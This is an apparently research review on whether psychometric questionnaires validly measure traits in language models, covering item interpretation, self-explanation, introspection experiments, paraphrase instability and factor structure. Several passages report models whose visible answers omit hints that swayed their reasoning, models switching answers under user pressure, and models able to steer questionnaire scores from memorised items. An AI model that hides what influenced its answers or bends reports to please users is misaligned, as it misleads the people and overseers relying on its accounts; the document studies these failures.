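Judgement may not exist as a separate stage in a language model. If a model has to answer immediately with a single letter, it produces that letter in one pass through the network, and researchers can't easily identify a step at which it weighs the evidence. A model that writes out its reasoning first has visible intermediate steps.

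At the response stage, a model assigns a probability to each option, and software then picks the most probable option or draws one at random. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of .55 and "neutral" .45. With random draws, some runs will produce "agree" and others "neutral", even though the model was in the same state before each draw. An interviewer can ask why the model gives "agree" the higher probability, but there is no reason why one run produced "agree" and another "neutral".

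In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin calls the general problem mechanistic substitution, meaning that the answer comes from a different process than the one the score's interpretation assumes. His example is a model that endorses "I feel anxious in social situations" because such words often occur together, not because of anything like anxiety. This could happen, but next-token prediction describes the model's task, not how the network performs it. A network could predict its next word partly by using something that functions like a disposition, though researchers who claim that it does still have to provide evidence.

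### Four readings of one item

Even a model that understands every word of "I like to go to parties" has to determine who "I" refers to. The table lists four possibilities.

| Who "I" refers to | What the model would be rating | A plausible answer | What the rating would describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical person | Whether people usually enjoy parties | 4 | Knowledge about people |
| The assistant character | Whether a friendly, helpful chatbot would enjoy parties | 4 or 5 | The character that developers created in post-training |
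| The model's output tendencies | Whether its own writing is sociable and talkative | Depends on the model | A possible disposition, if the rating is accurate |
| The model, taken literally | Whether it goes to parties and enjoys them | 1, or no rating | Its position on having a body and feelings |

Averaging makes this ambiguity hard to see. If a model answers as a typical person in 12 of 20 runs, scoring 4 each time, and as a literal machine in the other 8, scoring 1, its average is 2.8. A researcher would report slight introversion, although neither reading produced that result.

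The item also implies two separate things about the respondent, that it has an inner life ("like") and that it has a place in human society ("parties"). For *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, human annotators rated 300 items on each implication separately, because a model that denies having feelings might otherwise look the same as one that only objects to references to human circumstances. Some items imply more. Lin points out that worrying about the future, as people do, requires experience of time, a lasting self and a body that threats can harm.

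The instructions can suggest whom the model should answer as without fully settling it. One questionnaire prompt used by Fedorinina and colleagues tells the model in Russian that it is a person filling in a psychological questionnaire and asks for answers that match its own state and views. A model could reasonably respond as an average person, an invented individual or its usual assistant character labelled as a person.

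### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, which resembles thinking aloud. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) analysed such text as evidence of how models use questionnaire items. A model received one person's scores on 20 Big Five items and predicted that person's answers to another questionnaire. A second model then read the reasoning and listed which of the 20 items the first had relied on for each prediction.

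A model's reasoning can also reveal strategies that would distort a factor analysis. *CAPE* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, when answering personality items, sometimes tried to work out what pattern the user expected. When its earlier answers were in the context, it sometimes matched them or chose the majority answer.

However, writing out the reasoning changes the process under study. Ericsson and Simon argued that people can voice a thought they already have without altering it, but a model generates its answer partly from the reasoning it has just written. DeepSeek-R1 tended to overanalyse simple items and pursue several speculative lines of thought, which made its answers less consistent. An interview with a reasoning model therefore may not explain the ratings the same model gives when it has to answer with a single letter.

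### Probes in the same conversation

An interviewer can instead wait for the rating and then ask about it. Fedorinina and colleagues came closest to this. In a follow-up prompt, they asked models to explain the logic of their questionnaire answers, what they had relied on and how they had modelled subjective states. They also asked for one or two places where the model had departed from the "obvious" option, and for the limitations of language models that had influenced the final answer. These last two requests are leading, because a cooperative model will name a departure and a limitation even if it made no departure and no limitation influenced its answer.

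A deeper problem is that the model can see its earlier answer when it is interviewed. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, told two open models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. When the models were later asked what they had chosen, their answers were spread across the ten options. When the prompt instead included a secret choice, the models gave that choice about 99.9% of the probability.

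Shkolnikov also let the software draw an answer at random and left it in the conversation. The model then stuck to that answer in about 99% of continuations, and its explanations supported whichever option the software had drawn. For the party item, a model would probably explain why it likes parties if the draw was "agree" and why it is neutral if the draw was "neutral". Models can sometimes report a reason correctly, as they did when Shkolnikov put both a choice and a reason into the prompt beforehand.

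Seeing its earlier answer also affects what a model does next. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that models became more confident in an answer, and changed it less often, when they could see that they had given it. An interviewer who asks "How sure are you of your answer?" may therefore measure an effect of having the answer in the transcript.

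The wording of the probe matters too. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 15 models to choose the better of two texts, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. Some of the models that noticed the error relied on their earlier reasoning to do so. When the first reply contained only a label, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still almost always noticed the error.

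People did worse in a similar test. Wu's 50 human participants noticed only 9% of the swaps, but they could not look back at their original choice. The models were much more vulnerable to open pressure. When Wu stated a model's choice correctly but pushed it to switch, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. Interviewers should therefore quote the rating exactly and avoid suggesting that it was wrong.

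### Probes in a fresh conversation

A new conversation contains no earlier answer for the model to justify. The interviewer can show the model the item alone and ask what the item means, or show the item with a rating and ask what could explain the rating. Repeating this many times shows how often each interpretation comes up.

The drawback is that the model no longer has the activations that preceded its original answer, so it can only explain the rating as someone reading another respondent's questionnaire would. It is still the same trained network, so in principle it might predict its own answers better than an outsider could. *Looking Inward* (2024) found such an advantage after training models to predict their own behaviour, but the models failed on some properties of long responses. They also had no advantage in predicting whether hints or follow-up questions would sway them, which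 makes their self-reports poor evidence about response bias.

### Knowing the meaning and knowing the cause

Models can usually give good answers to probes about language, such as "What does 'parties' mean here?" To answer "Why did you choose 4?", a model has to report what produced its rating. Nisbett and Wilson showed that people often get this second kind of question wrong too, so models should not be held to a standard of perfect self-knowledge.

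*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives several reasons to expect models to do badly when asked what caused their answers. A model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, without access to information about how it produced its answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, and a tendency to please the user can shape the explanation.

A good explanation can even accompany bad judgement, since a model can describe a bias without being free of it. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models guessed which answer a seventeen-year-old had written and later explained their errors. DeepSeek V4 used words such as "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more often than any other model, and in the passages the researchers read, it applied them to its own reasoning. It also had the lowest accuracy and the highest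 stated confidence of the six when it judged the texts blind.

### How often reasoning mentions what changed the answer

Researchers can check a model's explanation of its answer if they already know one cause of that answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B differs from the model's first answer. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint.

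*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) applied this test to reasoning models, which produce "thinking" text before a visible answer. Across 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer, the results were:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the thinking text only | 55.4% |
| In both the thinking text and the visible answer | 32.4% |
| In neither | 11.8% |
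| In the visible answer only | 0.5% |

The models therefore mentioned the hint in about 88% of their thinking texts and about 33% of their visible answers. Some models had a much larger gap. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93.0% of its thinking texts and in none of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. An interviewer who reads only the visible answer could miss most of what the thinking text contains.

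*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that counting how often a model's reasoning mentions a hint is a crude test. A model might mention a hint while checking an answer it had reached by other means, and reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) uses a better method. It regenerates the reasoning from different points and measures how the distribution of final answers changes. This can distinguish a hint that changes one identifiable step from one that slightly biases many steps.

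The 88% figure is probably too optimistic for questionnaires, because a model can quote a hint from its prompt but not a habit of agreeing that it learned in training. Researchers could run a closer test by reversing the order of the answer options and checking whether models whose ratings change ever mention the order. This would resemble Nisbett and Wilson's experiment with the stockings.

### Whether ratings track an internal state

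Some experiments compare a model's self-reports with measurements taken inside the model. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) studied eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations, and at every turn the researchers asked it to rate separately, from 0 to 9, how happy, interested, focused and impulsive it was.

They also trained a probe for each state, which here means a direction in the activations rather than an interview question. For happiness, they had a model answer neutral questions while acting happy and then while acting sad, and took the difference between its average activations in the two conditions. Pushing the activations along these directions changed the models' writing in the expected way, which supports treating the probe scores as a measure of the tone a model expresses.

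The self-ratings hardly tracked the probe scores measured before the question. When a probe score was one standard deviation higher, the rating averaged only .02 to .11 standard deviations higher, depending on the state. With probe scores measured just after the question, as the model was about to answer, the rating averaged .09 to .33 standard deviations higher. The question also shifted the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same point after an ordinary user message.

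A question about the length of the previous reply shifted the scores just as much, so the emotional subject was probably not the cause. An abrupt request for a number may be enough to shift them. Either way, a researcher who wants to know the model's state during the conversation gets a rating that mostly reflects its state after the interruption.

The ratings contained some information. Pushing the activations along a probe's direction changed the matching rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But a rating was most strongly related to its own probe in only 9 of the 32. The models' ratings of themselves were also almost as closely related to their ratings of the user as to those of "the assistant".

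These results cover momentary states in small, compressed models that answered one wording without reasoning first. The shift of 3.1 standard deviations matters less for personality items, because a question can't easily disturb a lasting preference for company. The lack of specificity matters more, because a questionnaire with several scales assumes that answers about sociability and worry depend on different things.

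Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, asked larger commercial models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, and to rate their distress from 1 to 7 at each step. The models could also use a tool described as resetting their "internal processing state". The tool had no effect on the task, and none of the 200 runs succeeded, yet distress ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after the models used it. Claude Opus 4.5's ratings fell by 1.48 points after this tool and did not change after a neutrally described one.

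The models might have written what the tool's description suggested. Szeider adds that the description might instead have changed something inside the models, which they then reported accurately, much as a placebo can reduce a patient's pain. His data can't distinguish these explanations. Both are a problem for questionnaires, because their introductions also contain descriptions that could change the ratings. Telling the models to ignore such language did not remove the effect in Gemini or Grok.

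### Whether a model has special access to itself

A model can describe itself correctly without introspecting. If it says that it is an AI and doesn't go to parties, the statement is true, but the model may just be repeating something it learned in training. To show that a model is introspecting, researchers need evidence that its report depends on the state it describes.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for such evidence in 21 open models. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, like "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model's direct preference is

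direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

where P is the probability the model assigns to the sentence as text. The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better and calculated its preference from the probabilities of the two possible replies.

Both methods usually picked the grammatical sentence, but they agreed with each other only weakly (kappa of about .25). On the pairs where models disagreed enough to be informative, the correlation between a model's stated and direct preferences never exceeded .25.

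The comparison between models is the most useful part of the design. If a model can introspect, its statements should predict its own probabilities better than those of a near-twin, such as the same model trained from a different random start. Song and colleagues found no such advantage on grammar or on the simpler task of choosing the next word. The models had knowledge of grammar, but their answers gave no evidence of special access to their own probabilities. The same comparison would work for personality items. If a model's explanation of its party rating fits a near-twin's ratings equally well, the explanation could come from general knowledge of such models.

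Other evidence is positive, and most of it comes from experiments that change a model's activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted the activation pattern for a word, such as "dust", and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Under the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. It often reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, so in those trials it could not have inferred this from its own output.

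Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to an interview. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's response and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually said it had not. If he had also inserted the pattern for "bread" into its earlier activations, it tended to say that it had. Its reply therefore depended on its internal state before the answer, which the transcript does not show. This is the best reason to think that a probe can sometimes find out something real about an earlier answer if it is asked in the same conversation, since a fresh conversation would not preserve that internal state.

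But noticing an intrusion is much easier than explaining a rating, and an interview depends on the content of what the model reports. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment in large open models and found that the models could often detect that something had happened but could not reliably identify it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) also distinguishes detecting a concept from naming it, and reports that detection varied widely across 500 concepts, with 242 detected at least 32% of the time.

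Denials can be misleading as well. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model usually denied that anyone had injected a concept, although its activations contained clear signs of detection. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. So a model that says it has no access to its reasons might have some access, and what the interviewer tells it beforehand can affect whether it reports those reasons.

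### Pretesting questions meant for people

Researchers also use simulated cognitive interviews to find faults in questions before people answer them. *LLMs for survey pretesting*, an April 2026 working paper from the University of Essex, tested this with 20 deliberately flawed questions and seven questions from the European Social Survey as controls. The best version, a guided form of cognitive testing, found 75% of the known problems with few false alarms. Checking a 20-item questionnaire took less than an hour and cost a few dollars.

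The results depended on the prompt and the model. Open-weight models found more of the flaws but were much worse at telling flawed questions from good ones. The working paper recommends using the method alongside human testing, mainly for early screening.

This success doesn't show that models can explain their own answers. The researchers knew which flaws they had planted, so they could score the output without checking whether it described how the model produced its own answers. A model might correctly predict that some people will count a family dinner as a party and others won't, yet give the wrong reason for its own rating of 4.

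### What an interview can still do

An interview can reveal that an item is ambiguous even if the model doesn't accurately report what caused its answer. If a model takes "I" to mean a typical person in some fresh conversations and itself in others, researchers should check which reading it uses when it answers before treating its average rating as a measure of one attribute. Interviews can also reveal refusals that a forced choice hides. For example, a model may answer 1 to an item about parties because it rejects the idea that it could attend one, rather than because it dislikes them.

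The reasons a model gives are also useful as hypotheses. If a model's stated reason for disagreeing with an item is that it has no body, researchers can reword the item so that it doesn't require one, such as "I like conversations with many people at once", and ask again in a new conversation. They should design the change themselves because, according to *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models are poor at naming a small change that would alter their own answer, and tend to offer changes so large that the answer would obviously be different.

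A higher rating for the new version would support the stated reason but not prove it. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) tested reasons this way, by repairing the fault a model had named and asking again. It warns that a model might change its answer because the edit drew attention to something, made the text less natural or revealed that someone had altered it. Researchers therefore need a comparison edit that leaves the supposed obstacle in place, such as "I like to go to dinner parties", which still requires a body. If the rating rises just as much for that version, the lack of a body was probably not the reason.

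## Ways to establish item meaning without the model's own account

A model's explanation of its answer is at best a hypothesis, so researchers also need evidence about item meaning that doesn't depend on that explanation. They can ask experts whether an item makes sense for a language model, or reword the item and see whether the answer changes. They can also have people rate what the items are about and compare the ratings with the items' loadings on a factor. None of these methods directly shows how a model reads an item, but they can rule out some interpretations of the model's score.

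### Expert review

When people develop a test, they often ask experts to rate the relevance of each item to the construct on a four-point scale. The content validity index of an item is

I-CVI = number of experts who rate the item 3 or 4 / number of experts

When a panel has six or more experts, a common rule is that at least 78% of them must find the item relevant, which means at least five on a panel of six. This is fairly demanding, since an item would pass only about 11% of the time if all six experts decided by coin toss.

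Before experts can judge whether an item is relevant to a language model, they have to agree on what the construct would be in one. Lin argues that "conscientiousness" can't mean effortful self-discipline in a model, but could mean organised answers and careful attention to instructions. He recommends naming the new construct after the behaviour, for example "response-organization tendency". Researchers could call it "conscientiousness-analogous" if they argue for the connection to the human trait, and should use the human name only if tests have shown that the measurements are equivalent. Otherwise readers may commit the jingle fallacy of treating two things as the same because they share a name.

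Lin also gives rules for adapting items. An adapted item should keep its role in the theory but drop references to bodies, feelings and personal history. It should preferably describe a concrete situation in which the model makes an observable choice, and it shouldn't repeat a published item word for word, because the model may have seen that item in training. The experts should also look for items that only test whether the model can follow instructions. For example, a model can follow an instruction to describe how a very conscientious person would organise their week, whatever its own tendencies are.

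An adapted item can no longer measure the original construct. Lin's worked example begins with "LLM selfhood", which he renames "self-referential response consistency". In one sample item, a user writes "Tell me about quantum entanglement", and the model must choose between answering directly, pointing out the ambiguity, asking what the user means, and briefly covering every possibility. A chatbot can sensibly answer this item, but it seems to be about handling unclear requests, and an expert might reasonably say it has little to do with a self. Lin's article is a tutorial without data, so it doesn't test whether items adapted by these rules work better than the originals.

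### Factor analysis after the items pass

*Personality Without Persons?* comes closest so far to testing the advice to establish what items mean before running a factor analysis. Zierahn and colleagues first assessed the content validity of five Big Five inventories for language models, then gave the best one to 244 models from 49 families. They presumably used an adapted version, since only adapted items had reached sufficient content validity.

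The five factors did not appear even with better items, which suggests that unsuitable items were not the main reason earlier studies didn't find the Big Five in models. Four of the five dimensions merged into one, with correlations of at least .92. Two dimensions that correlate at .92 share about 85% of their variance, so it makes little sense to report them as separate traits.

Post-training could be part of the explanation. Zierahn and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models had systematically more desirable scores than their base versions. If training raises several desirable scores together, those scores will correlate in any sample that contains both kinds of model. But this effect would have to be very large to produce a correlation of .92 by itself. If half the sample were tuned models and the dimensions were unrelated within each half, the tuned models would have to score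 almost seven within-group standard deviations higher on each dimension. Differences among the tuned models, or a shared response bias, probably contributed too.

The other main result was that only 3% of the variance in scores lay between models. Its practical meaning depends on the source of the other 97%. If that were all random noise, researchers could average 100 scores for each model and obtain a reliability of .03 / (.03 + .97 / 100) = .76. That would be enough to rank the models fairly well, though the differences between them would be small compared with the variation in a single score. If much of the 97% came from differences between the five dimensions, such as high Agreeableness and low Neuroticism in nearly every model, more averaging would not make the models easier to tell apart.

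Zierahn and colleagues conclude that Big Five scores in language models don't measure a construct equivalent to human personality. Their evidence supports this well, and it's stronger than the evidence from earlier failures because they checked the content of the items first. Models could still have dispositions, since comparing the 244 models can't detect a disposition they all share.

There is also no strong reason to expect five factors once the constructs are redefined. Being organised and being kind are largely separate in people, but the same post-training may reward both in a chatbot, so models with more of one also have more of the other. In that case, the adapted items could be good and the single large factor could correctly describe how models differ.

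Expert review is also inherently limited because the experts interpret the items as humans. They can agree that "I keep my answers well organised" is relevant to a chatbot, but the model might still answer as a typical person would, or choose 4 regardless of the item's content. Researchers have to change the item to find out whether its content affects the answer.

### Rewording the items

The simplest way to change an item is to paraphrase it. If a model agrees with "I talk a lot" but not with "I speak a great deal", its first answer depended on something other than the sentences' shared meaning.

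Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, ran the largest test of this kind. Their PERSIST framework covers 25 open models and more than 2 million responses. They used the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, which has 27 items on narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. A language model wrote 100 paraphrases of every item, and two of the researchers checked and improved them. The researchers also put the items in 250 random orders. They set the temperature to 0 in these tests so that differences in the answers would come from the order or wording, not from random sampling.

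Changing the order of the items alone shifted the scores. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same item had a standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale. Paraphrasing made the answers more variable than reordering alone did in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but made no significant difference in the 19 smaller models. Perhaps reordering already made the smaller models' answers so variable that paraphrasing added little. The larger models may also have responded to small differences in meaning between the paraphrases, which would be a sign of good comprehension.

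Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour, which goes well beyond their data, since these consist of questionnaire answers. A standard deviation of 0.3 is also hard to judge without a comparison, because people's answers to single items vary too. If people's answers to an item have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate .70 between two occasions, each person's answers vary with a standard deviation of √(1 − .70), or about .55. But people usually answer weeks apart, and shuffling a questionnaire is a much weaker reason to change an answer than a gap of weeks.

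In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave reworded questionnaires to language models and people. The models' answers were highly sensitive to phrasing and inconsistent across versions. When the researchers repeated the questionnaires, the models' scores also fluctuated significantly more than people's. They propose that a model's "personality" depends on the input and is spread across many possible responses, unlike a lasting human trait.

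*Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) examined how 27 features of the prompt, including its language, affected GPT-3.5 Turbo's Big Five scores, and found a difference of more than 0.15 points in only 7 of 135 comparisons. This conflicts less with Tosato and colleagues' result than it seems to, because the 2023 study compared average scores for whole dimensions across many prompts, whereas Tosato and colleagues measured how much the answers to single items varied. If a new wording raises one answer and lowers another, the average for the dimension hardly changes.

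Averaging over paraphrases doesn't always remove the effect of wording. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared the 62 official statements of the Political Compass, a test of political views, with paraphrases of them. In English, the paraphrases moved four models' economic scores in the same direction, by 0.91 to 2.47 points on an axis from −10 to 10. A likely reason is that the paraphrases as a set were a little easier or harder to agree with, and averaging over more paraphrases in the same style wouldn't remove that difference.

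Whether such a shift matters depends on the claim. If a new wording moves every model by one point, their ranking stays the same, but no single score has a fixed meaning. If the wording affects some models more than others, the ranking changes too. For k wordings, the reliability of the differences between models is

reliability = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ᵢ / k)

where σ²ₘ is the variance between models and σ²ᵢ is the variance that arises because models react differently to the same wording. If the two variances are equal, one wording gives a reliability of .50 and ten wordings give .91. When models differ as little as they did in *Personality Without Persons?*, researchers would need many more wordings.

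### Items rewritten for models

Tosato and colleagues also tested whether models answer inconsistently because the items describe human lives. They rewrote items that refer to human experiences as statements about how a language model responds.

| Original item | Version for language models |
|---|---|
| Is depressed, blue | Focuses on negative aspects |
| Tends to find fault with others | Leans towards a critical tone |
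| I'll say anything to get what I want | Truth is secondary to reaching a goal |

The models' answers varied about as much on the rewritten items as on the originals (p = .286), so references to human life can't be the whole reason for the instability. The models also gave lower probabilities to their chosen answers on the rewritten items, possibly because these items were new to them.

It is less clear that the rewritten items measure the same things. A model that reviews computer code may focus on negative aspects all day, but that would not be a reason to call it depressed. Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the new items and describe the comparison as a preliminary check. Zierahn and colleagues started with content validity, which Tosato's study left out. Neither study found that adapted items solved the main problem.

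### What a stable answer shows

Suppose a model gives the same answer to all 100 paraphrases of "I talk a lot". This is useful evidence because it shows that the answer didn't depend on one particular phrase, but several explanations remain. The model may have a lasting tendency to talk a lot, it may choose 4 for every item, or it may be giving the answer expected of a friendly assistant.

The model may also recognise the questionnaire. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested whether models had memorised the items of well-known inventories, knew the scoring rules, and could choose answers to reach a target score. Most of the models showed contamination. The inventories included the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, the two that Tosato and colleagues used. A model that knows "Is talkative" belongs to Extraversion may also recognise a paraphrase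 of it. A model that knows the scoring rules may not use them when it answers, and the study leaves that question to future research.

Paraphrasing also leaves most of a questionnaire's semantic structure in place, because a paraphrase keeps the meaning. When Feng and colleagues paraphrased the items of one questionnaire, the contrast between items that belong together and items that don't was still 83.7% as large as before. A factor that comes entirely from the meanings of the items should therefore survive paraphrasing, so researchers can't treat a factor's survival as evidence of a trait.

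A changed answer to a paraphrased item is just as ambiguous, because the model may have reacted to an irrelevant word or the paraphrase may have meant something slightly different. To help tell these explanations apart, researchers can ask people to rate whether the two versions mean the same thing and check whether people also answer them differently.

Changing an item to test one explanation of a model's answers is usually more informative than paraphrasing it many times. Lin describes an experiment by Strachan and colleagues with stories in which someone says something hurtful without knowing an important fact. GPT-4 did badly when asked whether the speaker had known, but well when asked whether it was more likely that the speaker had known or hadn't. So GPT-4 could draw the inference but had avoided committing to an answer. LLaMA2-70B passed the standard test but failed to distinguish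 neutral stories from ones implying that the speaker did know. It had apparently been answering that the speaker didn't know, regardless of the story. Paraphrasing the original stories would not have revealed this, because that answer would still have been correct.

The same approach could work for personality items. If researchers suspect that a model disagrees with "I worry about things" because it denies having feelings, they can compare that response with its response to "I double-check things that could go wrong".

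### Finding the factor first

Researchers can also start with a factor and work back to the meaning of its items. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki and colleagues first found the Pinocchio Axis, which separates models by whether they present themselves as having experiences, and then tried to establish what it was.

For each of the 50 models, they reduced the answers on each of the 45 questionnaires to one score, then ran a principal component analysis on the scores. The first component, the Pinocchio Axis, explained 47.1% of the variance, and the second explained 12.0%. Scores on 32 of the 45 questionnaires had correlations stronger than .50 with the first component. For questionnaires on empathy, mindfulness and difficulties in regulating emotions, the correlations were at least .93. These questionnaires are supposed to measure different things, but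 they were almost interchangeable for comparing language models.

One of the 45 was the gavagai scale, which asks how changeable the respondent's gavagai is. Of the 50 models, 45 gave a valid answer to every item, and a parallel analysis of the answers kept two factors. Answers from the people who had attached no meaning to the word also produced two factors. The match could be a coincidence, and nobody asked the models what they thought the word meant.

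The researchers' first evidence of the component's meaning came from the words in the items. Items whose ratings rose with the component tended to resemble words for bodily symptoms and distress, such as "dizziness", "trembling" and "despair". Items whose ratings fell as it rose tended to resemble words about organisations and hospitality, such as "membership" and "catering". But this analysis explained only 6.9% of the differences between items, so the evidence was weak.

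### Answering as a typical human

For a second clue, the researchers changed the framing. In the neutral condition, the prompt did not specify who was answering. In another condition, it told the model to answer as a typical human and not as an AI. A model that refuses to attribute feelings to itself can still say how much a typical person worries. If models disagree about an item mainly because only some of them claim to have experiences, they should agree more once they all answer for a typical human. The researchers measured this with a variance ratio for each item:

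πᵢ = variance between models with the neutral prompt / variance between models answering as a typical human

For "Is curious about many different things", the ratio was 18. Across all items, the typical variance was about 61% lower when models answered as a typical human. Some of this drop would occur for any item, because the prompt asks every model to describe the same average person. Which items changed most is therefore more informative than the overall drop. When the researchers split the models into two random halves and ranked the items by change in each half, the rankings correlated .575 on average, so the differences between items were not just noise.

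The ratios also weren't very precise. When Plisiecki and colleagues estimated them again in a later study, the new values correlated .54 with the old ones for the same items and .39 for paraphrases. Models still agreed more on average when they answered as a typical human, but the size of the effect for each item depended heavily on its wording.

A third prompt instructed models to answer as themselves, using whatever in their own functioning came closest to the human experience each item described. This raised the variance between models by about 20%, and the main component still accounted for 41.3% of the variance in questionnaire scores. So the component appears even when the prompt specifies who is answering.

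The researchers then averaged each model's answers in the neutral condition, giving more weight to items with high variance ratios. This average correlated .864 with the component, which they took as support for the idea that the component concerns experience. The correlation is weaker support than it appears, because all the weights were positive and the formula did not flip reverse-keyed items, so a model that gives high ratings to everything would also get a high average. The result would be more convincing if an unweighted average correlated much less with the component. Response bias is a realistic concern because, in the later study, an index of acquiescence correlated .44 to .64 with one of the two dimensions into which the researchers divided the original component.

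### Rating what the items are about

The best evidence about the component came from people who rated the items. Three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated 300 items from 1 to 7 on six properties. They judged what each item would attribute to someone who sincerely agreed with it. For instance, "I feel a deep sense of meaning in my life" should get a higher rating for inner life than "My life has deep meaning", because only the first explicitly describes a feeling.

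For 289 of these items, the researchers could also calculate how closely the models' answers followed the component. The table shows how well the students agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), and how each property correlated with an item's association with the component.

| Property of the item | Agreement between raters | Correlation with the item's association |
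|---|---|---|
| Inner life | .645 | .225 |
| Observable behaviour | .677 | −.227 |
| Beliefs about other people or the world | .481 | −.052 |
| Dependence on human circumstances | .098 | −.031 |
| Pleasantness | .781 | −.316 |
| Social desirability | .726 | −.385 |

These properties overlap, since many items about inner life describe distress, which is both unpleasant and undesirable. The researchers therefore put all six into one regression. With the other five held constant, an item rated one standard deviation higher for inner life had an association .233 standard deviations higher (95% interval .054 to .413). The coefficient for social desirability was −.406 (−.653 to −.159). The intervals for the other four properties included zero.

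A model that scores high on the component therefore tends to agree with statements about inner life and with statements that make the respondent look bad. "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming" fits both descriptions. The name "Pinocchio" refers to the first tendency, although the second had the larger coefficient. One could just as well describe the component as a willingness to admit flaws.

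Together, the six properties explained 22.1% of the variation in how items related to the component. Much of the rest may be noise, because models gave exactly the same answer only 70.5% of the time when an item was repeated. The analysis did not estimate how much of the variation between models the six properties explain.

The numbers are modest, but the ratings provide evidence that the factor analysis could not. If models had ignored the items' content and differed only in how high they rated everything, the students' judgements about inner life should not have predicted which items followed the component. So what the items mean to people evidently has some bearing on how models answer them. But the ratings can't show that a model understands a particular item as the students did.

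The students' low agreement about human circumstances is also a problem for expert review. Reviewers who adapt a questionnaire for language models have to decide which items presuppose a human body, biography or social life, and this was the property the three raters hardly agreed on. Trained experts might do better. Agreement may also have been low because the items were too similar in this respect, since nearly all came from questionnaires about human lives. Still, anyone who relies on a panel for this judgement should report how well its members agreed.

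The rating scales also need checking. Seven of the ten items with the strongest negative associations came from one questionnaire, the BIS/BAS scales, which measure sensitivity to threats and rewards. They include "Criticism or scolding hurts me quite a bit", which one would expect at the other end of a dimension about inner life and admitted weaknesses. In the published BIS/BAS format, 1 means "very true for me" and 4 means "very false for me", so a higher number means less agreement. If the researchers gave the models this format and didn't reverse the scores, these associations have the wrong sign. The questionnaire has only 24 items, so correcting the scores would probably not change the main result much, but it could remove some of the strangest exceptions.

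Plisiecki and colleagues warn that a high position on this dimension shouldn't be taken as evidence of consciousness. A model may agree with "I am confused about how I feel" because of its training, a habit of agreeing or the character it is playing. Disagreement doesn't establish the absence of experience either, since developers can train a model to deny having any. The researchers suspect that post-training produced the dimension by making models agreeable while discouraging them from presenting themselves as human. They note that models from the same company can score far apart, which makes it less likely that companies are deliberately aiming for a particular position. For example, GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.34, the lowest of all 50 models.

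Starting with the factor let the researchers find a dimension that no human questionnaire was designed to measure. If they had admitted only items that experts considered suitable for language models, they might have excluded many of the statements about bodies and feelings on which the models differed most. But they chose which properties to rate after the word analysis had suggested that the component was about experience, which weakens the test. The students were unaware of this, but the hypothesis and its test still came from the same models' answers. A stricter test would have people rate new items first, use the ratings to predict which items will follow the component, and only then give the items to models that were not in the original analysis.

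## Whether questionnaire scores predict what models do

If a model has a trait, the trait should affect both its answers and its behaviour. Factor analysis compares answers only with other answers, and research on item meaning establishes what those answers are about. Researchers therefore have to look at the model's replies to find out whether it behaves as its answers suggest. A model could understand the item "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", agree with it in every run, agree with all the similar items, and still write short replies.

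*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites long-term studies in which people's Big Five scores predicted mortality, divorce and occupational attainment. Language models may not show the same link, because training might change how a model describes itself without changing its behaviour to match.

### How unreliable ratings limit a correlation

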